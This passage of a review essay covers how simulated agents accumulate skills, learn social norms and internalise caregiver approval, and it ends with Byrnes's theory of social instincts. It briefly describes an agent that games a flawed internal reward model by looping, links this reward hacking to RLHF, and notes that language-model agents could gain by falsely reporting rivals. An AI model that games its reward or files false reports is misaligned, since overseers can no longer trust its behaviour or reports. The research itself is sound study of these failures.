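| Goal Sequence | Visit goals of three types in a hidden order on a seven-by-seven grid | +1 for the correct next goal, −1 for a wrong one |
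| Travelling Salesperson | Visit every city by a short route without being able to see where all the cities are | More for shorter steps, −1 for returning to a city |

Goal Sequence is a variation on Ndousse's game. Its order of goals doesn't repeat, so an agent can't learn one circuit and keep following it. The agent sees only the nine squares in front of it.

Cook and colleagues built two versions of accumulation. In the first, a generation lasts a few attempts at a task, and the agent keeps what it learns in memory while its network's weights stay fixed. In the second, a generation lasts a whole training run, and what the agent learns is stored in the weights. They compare the first to accumulating knowledge and the second to accumulating skills.

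### Accumulation in memory

Agents first have to learn how to learn from others. During training, an agent makes several attempts at the same problem and keeps its memory from one attempt to the next. It shares the world with an "oracle", a program that has access to the answer. The chance of seeing the oracle at any step is

1 − k / (K − 1)

where K is the number of attempts and k counts them from zero. With four attempts, the agent sees the oracle all the time in the first attempt, two-thirds of the time in the second, one-third in the third and never in the last. Like DeepMind's expert dropout, this forces the agent to remember what it saw. Cook and colleagues also corrupted some of the oracle's information, so that it made mistakes and the agent had a reason to explore for itself.

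The oracle plays no part in the test, which uses new problems:

1. An agent with fixed weights and an empty memory makes its attempts at the problem.
2. The program saves the memory that the agent had at the start of its final attempt.
3. A new agent with an empty memory starts on the same problem. Beside it is the earlier agent, whose saved memory the program restores before every attempt, so that it keeps repeating its final performance.
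4. The new agent sees its predecessor less and less, and makes its last attempt alone. It then becomes the predecessor for the next generation.

In practice, each generation has several members. In Goal Sequence, the program picks the best of them as the model. In Memory Sequence, new agents see the whole previous generation, ranked by performance, and must learn how much attention to give each member.

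Memory Sequence shows why predecessors are useful. This version has only three possible digits, and an attempt ends at the first mistake. An agent makes between zero and two mistakes before it finds each new digit, so even with perfect memory it would get only about three digits into the sequence on its fourth attempt. A successor that copies these digits can use its own mistakes to find later ones.

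The generations outperformed agents that learned alone, in both Memory Sequence and Goal Sequence. In Memory Sequence, they eventually did better than the flawed oracles used in training. They also kept finding shorter routes in a six-city version of Travelling Salesperson, but the agent trained on that task for a single long life failed to learn much, so the researchers could compare the generations only with an agent trained for shorter lives.

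That failure suggests why generations help. In principle, a perfect learner with the same total number of attempts could get just as far alone, since it would make and remember the same discoveries. But real agents struggle to learn how to use a very long life. Dividing the attempts among several short-lived agents gives each one an easier problem, provided that each passes enough information to the next.

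### Accumulation in the weights

In the other version, each generation begins with a new network with random weights. It trains in a world with agents from the previous generation, whose weights no longer change. At first it sees them all the time, but the chance of seeing them falls steadily to zero by the end of training. It never receives their weights or any reward for behaving like them.

| Task | Result |
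|---|---|
| Memory Sequence | One generation of accumulation was enough to outperform an agent trained alone for five generations' worth of time |
| Goal Sequence | Generations outperformed an agent trained alone for as long as four of them combined |
| Travelling Salesperson, 24 cities | Two generations were enough to outperform an agent trained alone for five generations' worth of time, with less improvement afterwards |

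Cook and colleagues attribute the poor results of agents trained alone to primacy bias, a network's tendency to learn too much from its earliest experience and then stop improving. A new generation avoids this bias because it starts with fresh weights but can still see what its predecessors do.

A fresh start might therefore explain the improvement without any culture. To test this in Memory Sequence, the researchers periodically reset the last two layers of an agent's network. Resetting helped agents that trained alone, but combining it with accumulation worked better than either one separately, so learning from predecessors must contribute something that resetting doesn't.

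The comparison with a single life is also less equal than it looks, because experience is matched by time and each generation has several members learning in parallel, five in Memory Sequence and eight in Travelling Salesperson. More agents make it more likely that one finds a good solution for the next generation to copy. This could explain some of the advantage, although choosing whom to copy from among several individuals is also part of human culture.

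Neither version used an attention loss, though DeepMind's agent had ignored its expert without one. Cook's worlds are much smaller, and Memory Sequence has no landscape in which an agent could lose sight of its predecessors. This may have made social learning easy enough to discover through reward alone.

### Too much reliance and too little

The quality of the oracle in training determined how well later generations accumulated knowledge. In Memory Sequence, agents trained with an oracle that was too accurate learned to rely on it and didn't practise exploring, so they had little to add to what their predecessors knew. If the oracle was too random, agents never learned to use others' behaviour, and each generation had to start again.

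In imitation learning, by contrast, better demonstrations usually produce better students, because an imitator only has to match its demonstrator and doesn't have to improve on it, as an agent in a chain does. The best oracle for Goal Sequence was also imperfect, but it was more accurate than the best one for Memory Sequence. Cook and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent in Goal Sequence must first learn to find and follow the oracle, which is harder if following it often leads to mistakes.

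Even the successful agents in Goal Sequence relied on their predecessors a little too much. Their scores usually dropped slightly in the last attempt or two, when they were mostly or entirely alone.

*Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) describes a similar balance in cultural models generally, in which a lot of social learning usually helps as long as the population still does a fair amount of individual learning and exploration. This fits the tournament, where nearly pure copiers could win only because other agents or lucky mistakes provided something new to copy.

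More recent models differ on whether copying must also be accurate. *A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution* (2026) simulates agents that alternate between learning from one another and learning from their surroundings. It finds that accumulation depends less on accurate copying than on the two kinds of learning reinforcing each other and on agents learning more from those with good solutions. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) gives more importance to the information lost in transmission. Its learners pass on their estimates imperfectly, and each new learner starts from the version it receives. Many animals learn socially without accumulating culture, and the paper examines whether a small difference in how well a species communicates could become a large one over many generations.

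An agent's own abilities also affect whether copying helps. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* starts with 200 agents that learn only on their own and lets social learners appear by mutation. Selection favoured social learning most at intermediate levels of capacity, and more strongly in complex environments. With some combinations of capacity and environment, agents that copied others' beliefs did worse than agents that ignored those beliefs.

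### Knowledge that gets lost and knowledge that lasts

Knowledge doesn't always accumulate steadily. In *Language and Experience* (2025), agents learned ten simple video games over ten generations. Each agent played for only two lives and then wrote advice for its successor. Performance rose in every game that the first generation hadn't already mastered, but in two games later generations occasionally did worse than earlier ones. In one of these, a single wrong push could block all further progress, even for a player that knew the rules. Each agent had only one teacher, so it had nobody else to learn from if that teacher had a bad run.

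*Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026) examines what sustains a difficult invention. Its agents can gather wild food or farm, which means watering plants and spreading seeds long before there is anything to eat. Individual agents could discover farming by reinforcement learning if they gave enough weight to future rewards, but social learning made farming stable and allowed the population to keep growing. However, the model represents social learning by giving one agent a copy of another's policy. The recipient doesn't have to watch and work out what to do, so this is closer to inheritance than to the learning in Cook's experiments.

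Knowledge can also pass from machines to people and then persist without the machines. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes an experiment with 1,155 participants, who made ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the most valuable links. People tend to avoid such losses and so rarely find this strategy, but they can learn it from a demonstration.

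Some populations included machine players that had found the strategy. An earlier version of the study, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), reports that 90% of players in the first generation to learn socially chose a machine as their teacher. By the last generation, every player's chain of teachers led back to a machine. In 9 of the 15 populations with machines, people in every human generation learned the strategy. The AI system in Collins's simulation could not contribute such a discovery because it only averaged what people already knew. The experiment doesn't show continuing accumulation, though, since later generations were preserving a strategy that was already the best.

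### What accumulates

In Cook's experiments, agents accumulated skill at tasks that the designers rewarded. This accumulation meets Mesoudi and Thornton's four conditions for cumulative culture, but is further from the open-ended culture that Morgan and Feldman consider distinctively human. Each task had a best possible result, such as completing a sequence of 24 digits or finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Later generations got closer to these results but didn't find new kinds of problem to solve.

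None of the experiments tested whether values accumulate. Every generation had the same reward function, just as Keßler's expert and learners did, and the oracle was solving the same task. If a descendant visits the goals in the correct order, the reward is enough to explain it. A more informative experiment would give predecessors a different aim, such as collecting only one type of goal, and test what their successors choose when neither choice earns a reward.

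Aims may not pass on easily under this kind of training. Agents learn to use their predecessors' behaviour because it helps them earn their own reward, and they learn from flawed oracles to depart from it when it doesn't. Such an agent could inherit a lot of knowledge about how to get things while still wanting only what its own reward function taught it to want.

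## How agents take up norms and social approval

A predecessor that can praise or punish its successor changes the successor's rewards, because the learner can seek praise and avoid punishment for their own sake. Only demonstrating a task leaves those rewards unchanged. People use praise and punishment to maintain group norms and to raise children, and researchers have simulated both. In the group simulations, agents learn what their neighbours punish. In the parent simulation, an agent also learns to reward itself as its caregiver once did, which comes closer to acquiring a value.

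### A poisonous berry and a pointless taboo

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) built a small world in which eight agents gather berries of many colours. Every berry earns 4 points, and there are enough that agents don't need to compete. Pink berries are poisonous. The poison takes effect 100 steps after an agent eats one, and each berry the agent eats after that earns only 1 point.

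An agent gets no signal when it is poisoned. By the time its rewards drop, it has usually eaten plenty of other berries and met several neighbours, so it has little reason to connect the drop with the pink berry. The delay also makes the loss count for less, because these agents discount future rewards by 1% per step. A loss 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

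Agents can also fire a beam at one another. In some versions of the world, certain berries are taboo, and an agent that eats one changes colour. Only the other agents can see this mark, and it disappears once someone has punished the offender. The mark changes what the beam does to everyone's points:

| Target | Agent that fires | Agent that it hits | Group as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |
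| Marked for eating a taboo berry | +15 | −35 | −20 |

Köster and colleagues compared populations with no taboo, populations with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and populations with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. They call the taboo on the harmless berry a "silly rule". Human equivalents include rules about who may wear a skirt, which have no material effect apart from the punishment for breaking them.

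Agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo, with punishment following soon after the meal. After the early stages of training, populations with taboos earned more total reward than populations without them, even after subtracting all losses from punishment.

The silly rule makes agents give up a good berry and lose points, yet populations with both taboos earned the most for a considerable part of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found that the advantage over populations with only the poison taboo was statistically significant in the fourth, fifth and sixth, although the sixth was no longer significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The rule's main effect was therefore to speed up learning.

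### Why practice on a pointless rule helps

The agents soon stopped firing at unmarked neighbours, a mistake that lost them 20 points and gained them nothing. Then they got better at punishing marked neighbours, which involves spotting the colour, chasing them and aiming. They learned to leave taboo berries alone only after punishment had become quick and reliable.

Agents can use the same skill to punish anyone who eats a taboo berry, whatever its colour, but they have to learn to avoid each forbidden colour separately. A second taboo produces more offenders early on, which gives agents more practice at punishing. As they get better at it, everyone learns from the punishment to avoid the poisonous berries. In the later stages, populations with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than populations with one, even though their world contained twice as many of them.

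If this explanation is right, populations that punish more at the start should suffer less poisoning later. Among the 15 populations with only the poison taboo, early punishment and later poisoning had a correlation of −0.79. Among the 15 with both taboos, the correlation was −0.39, which could be due to chance. It may have been weaker because these populations all punished a lot and so varied less. Köster and colleagues also tested agents one at a time in an otherwise empty room with a single object. Agents from populations with both taboos were quicker to fire at a marked agent and slower to approach the poisonous berry than agents from populations with one taboo.

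In the same empty room, agents also avoided the harmless taboo berry, even though nobody was there to punish them. This could equally reflect a value or a habit, because the researchers had switched off learning for the test. An agent that lived alone and kept learning would eventually eat the berry and gain 4 points without being punished.

In this experiment, the designers decided which berries were taboo and rewarded agents for punishing offenders. Each correct punishment still loses the group 20 points, the value of five healthy berries. The simulation shows that agents learn a well-rewarded skill faster with more practice but, as Köster and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show why a society would start rewarding it.

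### Learning what the group condemns

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that can zap one another in a world with no predefined offences. Each agent learns what its group condemns by observing who gets zapped.

Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, the program records whether it does. A zap counts as disapproval and holding fire counts as approval. Every agent has access to all these records, including those of encounters it did not see, much as gossip spreads news of a scandal. Each agent uses the records to train a classifier, a network that estimates how likely the group is to disapprove in a given situation. Training reduces this measure of error:

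loss = −(1/M) Σ [z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))]

M is the number of encounters, c is what the agent with the beam saw just beforehand, z is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it didn't, and Ψ(c) is the classifier's estimate of the chance that the agent would fire. If the classifier estimates a 90% chance, the encounter adds 0.11 to the sum when the agent fires and 2.30 when it doesn't.

The agents also have an inborn motive to punish as the group does, in the form of an intrinsic reward:

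| What the agent does | Classifier's estimate | Intrinsic reward |
|---|---|---|
| Zaps | At least 50% | +α |
| Zaps | Below 50% | −β |
| Holds fire | Any | 0 |

In most of the experiments β was twice α, so the penalty for punishing the wrong agent was twice the reward for punishing the right one. In the berry game described below, α was 0.2 and β was 0.4.

The desire to join in with punishment is instinctive, but its targets depend entirely on the group. Agents get an intrinsic reward for punishing others in line with the group, but not for behaving well themselves. They comply to avoid being zapped, which freezes them for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards loses them 10 points and removes them from the game for a while.

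Researchers dispute whether people have a dedicated motive of this kind. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much human enforcement comes from simpler and more general processes. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar and usually find unexpected events unpleasant. Seeing normal behaviour therefore makes people feel good and act friendlier, while seeing odd behaviour makes them feel bad and act less friendly. An agent built on this theory would need no special reward for punishment, but it would still favour common behaviour over good behaviour, as Vinitsky's agents do.

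### Agreeing on a berry that nobody prefers

Vinitsky and colleagues tested these agents in two games that require both cooperation and agreement. In the berry game, 16 agents share an orchard of red, green and blue berries. Half get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other. Agents can replant a patch in another colour. A colour grows faster the more of the orchard it occupies, so everyone benefits if the group settles on one. But replanting takes time an agent could spend eating, and the agents disagree about which colour to choose.

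The rules of the game allow a rough comparison of the possible orchards, assuming that agents eat whatever grows:

| Orchard | Berries, relative to an even mix | Average points per berry | Points, relative to an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix of three colours | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |
| All red or all green | 3 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| All blue | 3 | 1 | 2.25 |

An agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey when it eats without planting, so neighbours can recognise both freeloaders and agents that plant the wrong colour.

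Groups with the classifier and the motive to punish were more likely to converge on one colour than groups of ordinary reinforcement learners, and they earned more reward overall, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. The same was true in a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, where apples grow only if the group concentrates on cleaning one kind. Agents zapped each other about as often as before in the berry game and more often in Cleanup, so the improvement must have come from choosing their targets better.

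Agents come to agree through a bandwagon effect. They begin by zapping more or less at random, and some colours happen to attract more zaps than others. The classifiers learn this slight pattern, and the intrinsic reward strengthens it until it soon becomes a norm. Which colour wins therefore depends largely on chance. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers. An all-blue orchard is much better than a mixed one, but these groups punish agents that try to plant a better colour.

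In Cleanup, Vinitsky and colleagues also changed parts of the design to see which mattered. When agents could learn only from zaps they had seen themselves, groups still did better than ordinary learners, but by a smaller margin. Making the reward and penalty for zapping equal reduced the benefit slightly.

The classifier's training had to stop at a set point, because when it continued, the group's earnings rose early and then fell. The researchers could not establish why. Agents may have gone on zapping cooperative neighbours at random after most freeloading had stopped, which would train the classifiers to label cooperation as condemned. Or the classifiers may have lost the ability to classify behaviour that no longer occurred. Once training stops, an agent's idea of what the group condemns is fixed for the rest of its life.

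The classifier's input is a single image, so it can recognise an offence only if the offender looks different. For example, it could not learn a norm against jumping a queue unless queue-jumpers changed colour.

### Newcomers who must work out the rules

A more recent test, *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), puts language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, as newcomers into simulated cafés, shops and other places where a community already enforces a hidden norm. The 50 norms are all arbitrary. Some forbid entering part of the room or allow movement only on certain turns, while others set the shape of a queue or who may take which seat. When anyone breaks the norm, a red cross appears on them for one step. At least one of the other agents breaks it while the newcomer is learning, so the newcomer has a chance to see the punishment.

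The newcomer has 200 steps to pursue its own errands, watch the others and write down what it thinks the norm is. It then attempts new errands using its final belief, which it can no longer revise. Li and colleagues count a test as a success only if the newcomer finishes both parts of its errand and never breaks the norm.

| Newcomer | Success in a familiar layout |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
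| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| Reinforcement learners, a million training steps for each norm | 12.7% at best |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm (25 of the norms) | 88.0% |

The human figure is based on the best human performance for each norm, so a typical person may well do worse. A more informative result is that GPT-5.6 Sol could usually follow a norm when it knew it, which shows that its main difficulty was discovering norms.

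The models' beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw another agent punished, and hardly at all after they saw others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol became convinced that agents had to keep their distance from members of other social groups. It saw 173 violations of this imaginary rule go unpunished, and dropped the belief only when it received a red cross itself. Vinitsky's agents don't have this weakness, because their classifiers train on all agents' punishments and on every occasion when nobody punished.

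The models were better at telling a norm from a shared habit. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and it still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms.

Training helped a small model only a little. After it practised choosing permitted actions and judging other agents' actions, its success rate on norms that were new to it rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others. Larger models might benefit more. The test is easier than real life in some ways, because Li and colleagues keep each norm fixed and make every punishment immediate and public.

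### Approval that continues after the caregiver leaves

A newcomer that has worked out a norm knows what others will punish, but it may not care about the norm itself. People often keep doing what their parents praised long after the praise stops. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) proposes a mechanism for this.

Their agent lives on a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square. It can turn on the spot or move forward. Moving forward costs 0.045 points, and the world itself offers no other reward. A caregiver watches the agent and gives it 0.4 points whenever it reaches the green square, after which a new grid appears. The agent's total reward, or utility, is

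U = Rₑ + Rₛ

where Rₑ is the reward from the environment and Rₛ is the social reward from the caregiver. If the green square is four moves away, the trip costs 0.18 and earns 0.4, a gain of 0.22. Without the caregiver it is simply a loss of 0.18, while turning on the spot costs nothing.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learned to go to the square while the caregiver was there. The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, and the agent soon stopped going to the square.

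Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the agent an internal social reward model, a network that takes in the agent's situation and action and predicts the caregiver's feedback. While the caregiver is present, the agent stores the feedback it receives, and the network trains on these records to reduce the squared difference between its prediction Rᵢ and the real social reward Rₛ. Once the caregiver has gone, the prediction takes the place of the feedback:

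U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. With this addition, the agent kept reaching the green square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

A fixed policy would also have kept the agent going to the square, but an internal reward lets the agent keep learning. To test this advantage, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents with a caregiver on grids with one obstacle and then moved them to grids with five. Some agents kept their old policy, some continued to learn from their internal reward, and some continued to learn from the caregiver's feedback. Learning from the internal reward worked significantly better than keeping the old policy. It did not differ significantly from learning from the caregiver, although ten runs of each kind may have been too few to detect a modest difference.

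The internal reward model may handle new grids more easily than a policy does because its task is simpler. A policy has to choose a series of moves around the obstacles, while the reward model only has to detect that the agent has arrived, which looks much the same however many obstacles there are.

### Learning to help

In another experiment, a second player's goal is to reach the green square, but a boulder blocks the only way. The agent can pick up the boulder and put it somewhere else. The caregiver rewards the agent only when the other player reaches the square.

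Ordinary learners and agents with an internal reward both learned to clear the path. After the caregiver left, the ordinary learners stopped helping, while the agents with an internal reward continued to help on new grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare these agents' motivation to the warm glow people feel when they do something generous.

The experiment does not fully support the comparison. The other player always headed for the green square, so the agent may have learned to value that player's success or only the sight of a player on a green square. Changing the player's destination would distinguish these possibilities, because only an agent that valued the player's success would clear the way to the new destination.

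The timing of approval can also teach an agent the wrong value. Many parents would praise the agent as soon as it moved the boulder, because it would have nothing more to do. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner warn that an agent like theirs would then learn to value moving boulders, and would presumably keep moving them even when they were in nobody's way. The agent would need an additional ability to tell whether the caregiver approved of the action itself or its result.

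### When the internal reward is wrong

An internal model trained on too little data can reward the wrong behavior. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained one with a twelfth of the usual data and then removed the caregiver. As the agent continued to learn, its internal reward went up, but it reached the green square less often. It had found that it could earn internal reward by moving in loops without reaching the square.

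A small error is enough to cause this. Suppose the model wrongly predicts 0.1 points of approval each time the agent turns towards the green square. The agent can then collect 1 point by turning back and forth for the 20 steps of an episode, with no penalty for moving forward. One real trip would earn it 0.4 points minus the penalty for walking. A caregiver would never approve of the turning, but the caregiver is no longer there to correct the mistake.

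Researchers call this reward hacking, when an agent scores well on the measure it was given without achieving what the measure was for. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models, carries a similar risk. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that this method resembles their own design.

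They also use the failure to suggest when a young learner should become independent. More time with a caregiver makes the internal reward more accurate, but it uses up the caregiver's time and delays the learner's productive life. If B(n) is the benefit to the learner after n pieces of feedback and C(n) is the total cost, the learner is ready when

∂B/∂n < ∂C/∂n

The learner should leave childhood when the burden of the next piece of feedback would outweigh its benefit. Neither the learner nor the caregiver can easily measure that burden or benefit, but Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cultural evolution could find a suitable length of childhood by trial and error.

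### A value or a stand-in for approval?

By the definition of values given earlier, there is a good case that the agent values the green square rather than only imitating someone else's approval. It pursues the square when nobody is there to reward it, and it learns new routes to the square in unfamiliar grids, which habit alone would not explain.

The looping agent is consistent with this because it also pursues something for its own sake, although it pursues the wrong thing. The learner acquires a prediction of feedback from the caregiver and then treats that prediction as a goal. If the prediction is accurate, the learner's goal matches the caregiver's wherever the two have been tested. Otherwise, the learner acquires a value that nobody intended to teach.

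The equation for U raises a more serious doubt about how far the agent has internalised the norm. When the caregiver is present, P is 1 and the internal reward has no weight. If a caregiver returned and said nothing, the agent would get no reward for reaching the green square and would unlearn the behaviour. If a different caregiver rewarded the agent for staying away, the internal reward would do nothing to counteract the new one.

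*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests measuring how far people follow a norm for its own sake by how little their compliance depends on outside reward. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent would score high when alone and very low in company. They tested only what happened when the caregiver left, so its behaviour when the caregiver returns is a prediction from their equation. A simple change would be to let the internal reward keep some weight when others are present. The agent could then have its own reasons to resist them, with good or bad results.

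Approval is also rewarding by assumption, since the agent's utility includes Rₛ from the start. In people, something in the brain has to make approval rewarding, and Steven Byrnes attributes this to an inborn mechanism he calls Approval Reward.

### Harmful norms spread in the same way

None of these mechanisms depends on whether a norm does any good. Köster's agents could not distinguish the poison taboo from the silly rule, because both berries produced the same mark and the same punishment. If the only taboo had been on the harmless berry, the population would presumably have learned to enforce it while everyone went on eating poison. Vinitsky's classifiers record how often the group punishes something, not what harm it does, and Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms. If Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's caregiver had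 rewarded the agent for keeping the other player away from the green square, the internal model would have learned that equally well.

Ordinary rewards give agents a little resistance to social pressure. In the berry game, some mostly blue orchards became slightly less blue late in training, perhaps because no agent preferred blue. But a punishment only has to outweigh what an agent gains by disobeying, and an agent that disobeys risks losing 35 points for a berry worth 4. The agent on the five-by-five grid has even less to counter the pull of approval, since the only other part of its reward is a small penalty for moving.

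Agents can also have a reason to abuse punishment. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes competitive settings in which language-model agents can report one another for breaking norms, and an agent removed as a result earns nothing from then on. Because one agent's gain is another's loss in these settings, an agent could benefit from falsely reporting a rival unless the system checks reports carefully.

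A norm may also persist after it stops being useful. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* gives the example of a robot that learns how to behave from children's stories, some of which reflect ideas about parenting that people have since abandoned. The robot might then help those ideas persist. Vinitsky's agents could also preserve outdated norms, because their classifiers stop learning partway through training. An agent whose caregiver has left could do so too, because its internal model receives no further feedback.

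## Simulating human social instincts: Byrnes's theory and the aintelope project

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent received approval as points, but children receive it as a smile or a tone of voice, and later as remarks that take some thought to recognise as compliments. Something in the brain has to turn all of these into reward. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has spent several years trying to work out how. He wants to know because someone may one day build brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI with learning and motivation similar to those of the human brain, and would then have to write its reward function.

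Byrnes set out his answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), an online essay that he later turned into a preprint of the same title (2026). Meanwhile, a group of volunteers started the aintelope project to try out such ideas in simulated agents.

### A brain in two parts

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. In his view, it starts life with random connections, like an untrained neural network, and learns everything a person knows. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genes specify in detail. These circuits trigger inborn reactions and supply innate drives, such as the drive to eat when hungry or avoid pain. Keßler's forager is similarly divided into a table that learns and a reward function that doesn't.

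When an animal is undernourished, one group of neurons in the hypothalamus produces a feeling of hunger, rewards the cortex for getting food, and reduces fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. Byrnes expects to find similar circuits behind social drives.

His main example is the wish to be liked and admired. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), he gives several reasons for thinking it is innate. Children want admiration from a very young age, even when it brings them nothing else. An adult would probably be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks admires them than that an obscure official does, even if the official could do more to help them. The wish seems to exist in every culture, but its strength varies widely between people, as sensitivity to pain does.

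None of this is conclusive, because children get food and comfort from adults who are pleased with them and could learn to value approval for that reason. However, *Social drives 1* (2025) argues that a learned desire lasts only while it still predicts reward. If that is right, a lifelong wish for the admiration of people who can do nothing for us needs a reward of its own.

### Concepts without labels

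A fixed circuit can easily detect sugar on the tongue, but it is harder to see how one could detect an insult. Suppose an acquaintance, Rita, makes a political remark that implies you are stupid. You understand the remark through a pattern of activity in your cortex that depends on what you have learned about Rita, politics and conversation. Your genes can't have connected that pattern to your hypothalamus, because the pattern didn't exist when your brain was forming. A learning algorithm could make the connection, but it would need a signal indicating which patterns were insults.

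Byrnes compares the cortex to a huge table of unlabelled entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Areas of the cortex specialise, so a fixed circuit might be able to tell a sound from a sight. But this specialisation wouldn't help it distinguish the news that Xiu finds you attractive from the news that Fang does, even though you might react very differently to each. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, because the fixed circuits need some way to connect learned symbols to what they mean.

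Most of the simulations described so far avoid this problem. Wang's players had direct access to one another's points, and Köster's agents changed colour when they broke a taboo. A person has to work out who is doing well and who has done wrong before an instinct can respond.

Young geese solve a simple version of the problem through imprinting. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to a prominent object it sees, usually its mother but possibly a boot or a box, and then follows it around. Byrnes suggests that a crude visual detector recognises something vaguely mother-like and trains a predictor to respond to whatever the gosling is looking at. When the critical period ends, the training stops permanently. The predictor can now recognise one particular mother, and its output goes to a fixed place in the Steering Subsystem, where a circuit can use it to reward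 the gosling for staying close. The genes don't need to specify what she looks like. Byrnes presents this as an exercise in designing such circuits and says he hasn't studied the research on imprinting deeply.

### A spider out of sight

A gosling only has to recognise something in front of it, but people also react to things they can't see. *Social drives 1* gives the example of a spider. An inborn detector can produce a negative reward when a large spider is in view, but not when you have reason to believe one is behind the sofa. Both spiders could be dangerous, so both should be unpleasant to think about.

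Ordinary learning does not solve this problem, even though a hidden spider brings to mind many of the same concepts as a visible one. Suppose that a visible spider produces a reward of −1, and that the resemblance gives the learner an initial estimate of −0.8 for a hidden one. The actual reward for a hidden spider is 0, so with a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate halves at each encounter and reaches −0.025 after five. The learner discovers that hidden spiders carry no penalty, and it will also discover that it can avoid the penalty for a visible spider by closing its eyes.

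Generalisation therefore has to occur inside the system that produces the reward. Byrnes attributes this to what he calls short-term predictors, which he places mainly in the amygdala and nearby parts of the brain. A predictor receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict an inborn reaction, such as alarm at the sight of a spider. Its prediction alone can then trigger the reaction. The thought of a spider behind the sofa now produces real alarm and negative reward, so the learner continues to avoid the sofa.

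If the predictor never stopped learning, it would have the same problem, because it would learn that the detector doesn't respond to hidden spiders. Byrnes proposes that the Steering Subsystem also controls when the predictor learns. The predictor updates while the person is paying attention to what they can see. When they are remembering or imagining something, it still makes predictions but doesn't learn. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's internal reward model similarly stopped learning when the caregiver left but kept producing rewards.

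The sight of a spider also forces the person to pay attention to it. Otherwise, someone who was daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider ran past might learn to be afraid of Taylor Swift.

### Sensing what someone else feels

Byrnes uses the same components to explain how a fixed circuit could respond to another person's feelings. He proposes that inborn detectors for faces, voices and other signs of a conspecific (a member of the same species) switch on a signal he calls "thinking of a conspecific". A predictor can also switch on this signal when the other person is absent.

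Suppose you notice Zoe, who looks tense:

1. Your detectors respond to her face, the signal comes on, and you turn your attention to her.
2. For a fraction of a second, the signal makes your brain disregard sensations from your own body.
3. The part of your cortex that models your feelings settles on whatever fits your other thoughts. These are about Zoe, so it represents tension.
4. A predictor that learned to recognise tension from your own experience responds. Its learning is switched off, so it doesn't learn that your body is actually calm.
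5. The Steering Subsystem receives a prediction of tension while the signal is on. It can treat this combination as a sign that someone else is tense.

Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It is faster and less deliberate than what people usually mean by empathy, and it can lead to envy or spite as well as kindness. It also differs from a reaction to Zoe herself. If she is a tyrannical boss, a separate predictor may make you feel stressed when you see her, even if she is in a good mood.

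The 2022 version of the theory was simpler. It held that the thought of another man being punched in the stomach overlaps with the thought of being punched yourself, so it should produce a weaker version of the same cringe. But punches to other people don't hurt you, so a predictor that kept learning would lose this response, just as the learner above lost its fear of hidden spiders. The newer version prevents this by controlling attention and learning.

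Byrnes expects social instincts to respond to what other people seem to feel, and not directly to what they see or think, because of which circuits the Steering Subsystem has. It has circuits for states such as pain and arousal but none for saxophones, so an inborn reaction can't respond directly to your thought that Zoe is looking at a saxophone.

### Friends, enemies and four kinds of reward

Whether another person's pleasure is good or bad news depends on who they are. Byrnes proposes an inborn setting that ranges from friend to enemy. It might move towards "friend" when someone brings you food, for example, or when you associate them with other good experiences. He also proposes that your momentary arousal, a measure of how much seems to be at stake, makes the reaction stronger or weaker. A simplified formula for the circuit is

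reward = A × F × V

A is your arousal, F is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and V is positive if the other person seems pleased and negative if they seem displeased. The formula applies only while the "thinking of a conspecific" signal is on.

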